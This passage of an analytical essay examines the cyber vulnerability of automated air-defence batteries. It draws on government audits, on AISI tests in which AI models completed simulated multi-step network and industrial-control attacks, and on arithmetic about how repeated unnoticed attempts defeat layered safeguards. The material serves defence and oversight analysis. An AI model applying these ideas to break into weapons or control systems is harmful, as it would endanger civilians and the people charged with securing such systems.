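The usual safeguard against software tampering is a digital signature. The developer calculates a short fingerprint of the finished software and signs it with a secret key. The battery's computer recalculates the fingerprint, checks it against the signature and loads the software only if the two match. This stops changes made after signing, but not a flaw that an insider added earlier, so a second team should review the software before anyone signs it. That review can delay urgent fixes. The corrected Patriot software of 1991 reached Dhahran a day too late even without such a review.

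Relying on one supplier adds to the risk. Gopalaswamy and Dant warn that one company running the software that links Golden Dome's sensors and weapons would be a single point of failure and have leverage over the government. They want the government to specify open interfaces and appoint a neutral integrator.

Official audits give reason to doubt that American weapons have been well protected against hacking. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reports that testers took control of systems under development relatively easily and largely without detection. Between 2012 and 2017, they found flaws in nearly all such systems that could make a mission fail. CyberScoop describes one test in which two people gained access to a system within an hour and full control within a day. The audit covers many kinds of weapons and does not show that anyone could take over an air defence battery.

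Some of the weakness began in the contracts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) found that the contracts for three of five programmes had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them. The Army published guidance in 2022. In May 2026, Navy officials told GAO that they expected to finish their own guidance by the end of fiscal year 2028.

In April 2019, Army testers acted as attackers against a new version of Patriot's software. DOT&E's *Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3)* reports "some Patriot cybersecurity shortfalls" but leaves the details to a classified report. The Army did not assess the radar, although the approved test plan required it. The radar creates every track, so an attacker who corrupted it could feed false data to the rest of the system. DOT&E recommended including the radar and launchers next time.

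The most recent public review covers the wider American missile defence network. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a chapter of its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), lists cyber attack among the network's top five challenges. According to the chapter, nobody has rigorously tested the network as a whole against such attacks in realistic conditions. Delays and unavailable equipment have reduced the scope of cyber tests, and the Missile Defense Agency has declared some components untestable in their current form.

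Testers did examine individual parts that year, including an early-warning radar at Fylingdales in England, which they tested against attackers inside or near the site. None of the cyber tests listed in the chapter involved Patriot. Testing parts separately can find flaws in each, but it may miss an attack that passes false data from one part to another.

### Whether AI raises the threat

In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, on a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps, from first exploration to full control, and AISI estimated that it would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

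By May, a newer version had succeeded in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It also completed a second simulation in three of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the second simulation as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

None of these tests involved a weapon system. The model started with access to the network, and gaining that access may be the hardest step in attacking an isolated battery. Nobody defended the network, and setting off alarms had no consequences. AISI says the results do not show how such models would perform against defended systems in the real world.

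Later tests by the security company Irregular came somewhat closer to real equipment by giving models tasks on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. The company's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the OpenAI model succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy tasks, compared with 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, American agencies warned that attackers were using AI against industrial controllers and that it greatly reduced the expertise and time they needed (The Record). The agencies advised operators to disconnect the controllers from the internet, but weapons are normally kept offline already.

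Restricting access to the best AI models delays misuse only briefly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that models anyone can download trail the leading ones by four to seven months, and developers cannot withdraw them or monitor their use. That gap is short compared with the service life of an air defence system such as Patriot, which has been in use for about 40 years.

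Procurement is also slow compared with the growth in AI models' cyber capabilities. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that continued from May 2026 until the Navy's deadline for its contract guidance, the length would double about six times, a roughly 60-fold increase. AISI stresses that its curve is not a forecast.

AI therefore probably increases the threat most to the suppliers, maintenance computers and office networks around a battery, where ordinary software is common. It helps less with deceiving a radar, because that requires equipment in the right place. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do, and they have the advantage of access to the source code.

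### Raising the cost of an attack

Defenders of automatic systems can reply that no safeguard has to be perfect. Isolation, signed software and human checks force an attacker to spend more, recruit insiders and risk discovery. If an attacker has to get past all three and has an independent 30 per cent chance against each, the chance of defeating them all is 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent.

The reply is sound only if defenders notice failed attempts. An attacker who can try 50 times unnoticed, with the same chance each time, has a 75 per cent chance of succeeding at least once:

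1 − (1 − 0.027)^50 ≈ 0.75

If the first failure leads the defenders to change their keys and inspect the system, the chance stays much closer to 2.7 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody can measure an opponent's skill the way engineers measure how often a part fails.

Isolating a battery can also make it more likely to shoot down the wrong aircraft, as the loss of the British Tornado in 2003 suggests. A battery needs outside information to recognise innocent aircraft, but every connection that supplies this information gives an attacker another way in. A one-way link that carries data into the battery but cannot deliver new software reduces the risk of attack, although the data may still be false.

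An opponent who corrupts a radar picture also deceives an officer who sees only that picture. Deceiving a fighter pilot flying alongside the aircraft is a different and much harder task, but automatic fire removes the pilot's visual check.

### When lawful controllers widen the rule

None of these barriers stops a government that holds all the keys. It can authenticate its own orders, sign its own software and change the trigger rule openly. There might be good reasons to lower the minimum target speed from 400 to 200 metres per second so that the system can fire at cruise missiles, but this would also allow it to fire at airliners.

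Governments have misused their powers over civil aircraft before. In May 2021, Belarus told the crew of a Ryanair flight from Athens to Vilnius that there was a bomb aboard and sent a fighter. The airliner landed in Minsk, where police arrested an opposition journalist and his companion. The International Civil Aviation Organization later found that the bomb threat was deliberately false. The fighter did not fire, but if the crew had flown on, a government with an automatic system could have presented them as hijackers ignoring orders.

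Mission creep can happen without such deceit. Peru's interceptor crews gradually departed from their own procedure, and Germany set a looser threshold for drones than it had for airliners. An automatic system introduced against missiles could similarly be extended to drones and then to light aircraft, with each extension seeming a small step from the last.

Parliament can set legal limits on what the system may shoot down, and engineers can build some of them into hardware, so that changing them takes a public vote or a workshop visit. But an enemy can then design weapons that stay just outside the limits, and a government facing a new threat may lose months changing them. Requiring independent consent to widen the limits, while letting commanders narrow them at once, keeps some flexibility.

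Someone outside the chain of command must also be able to inspect the system. This check is weakening in the United States. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, reports that DOT&E cut the number of programmes it oversees from 251 to 152 after losing more than half its staff. On 30 July 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports, and the Pentagon said this was to strengthen operational security (POGO). The reports were still online in mid-August for anyone who knew the addresses.
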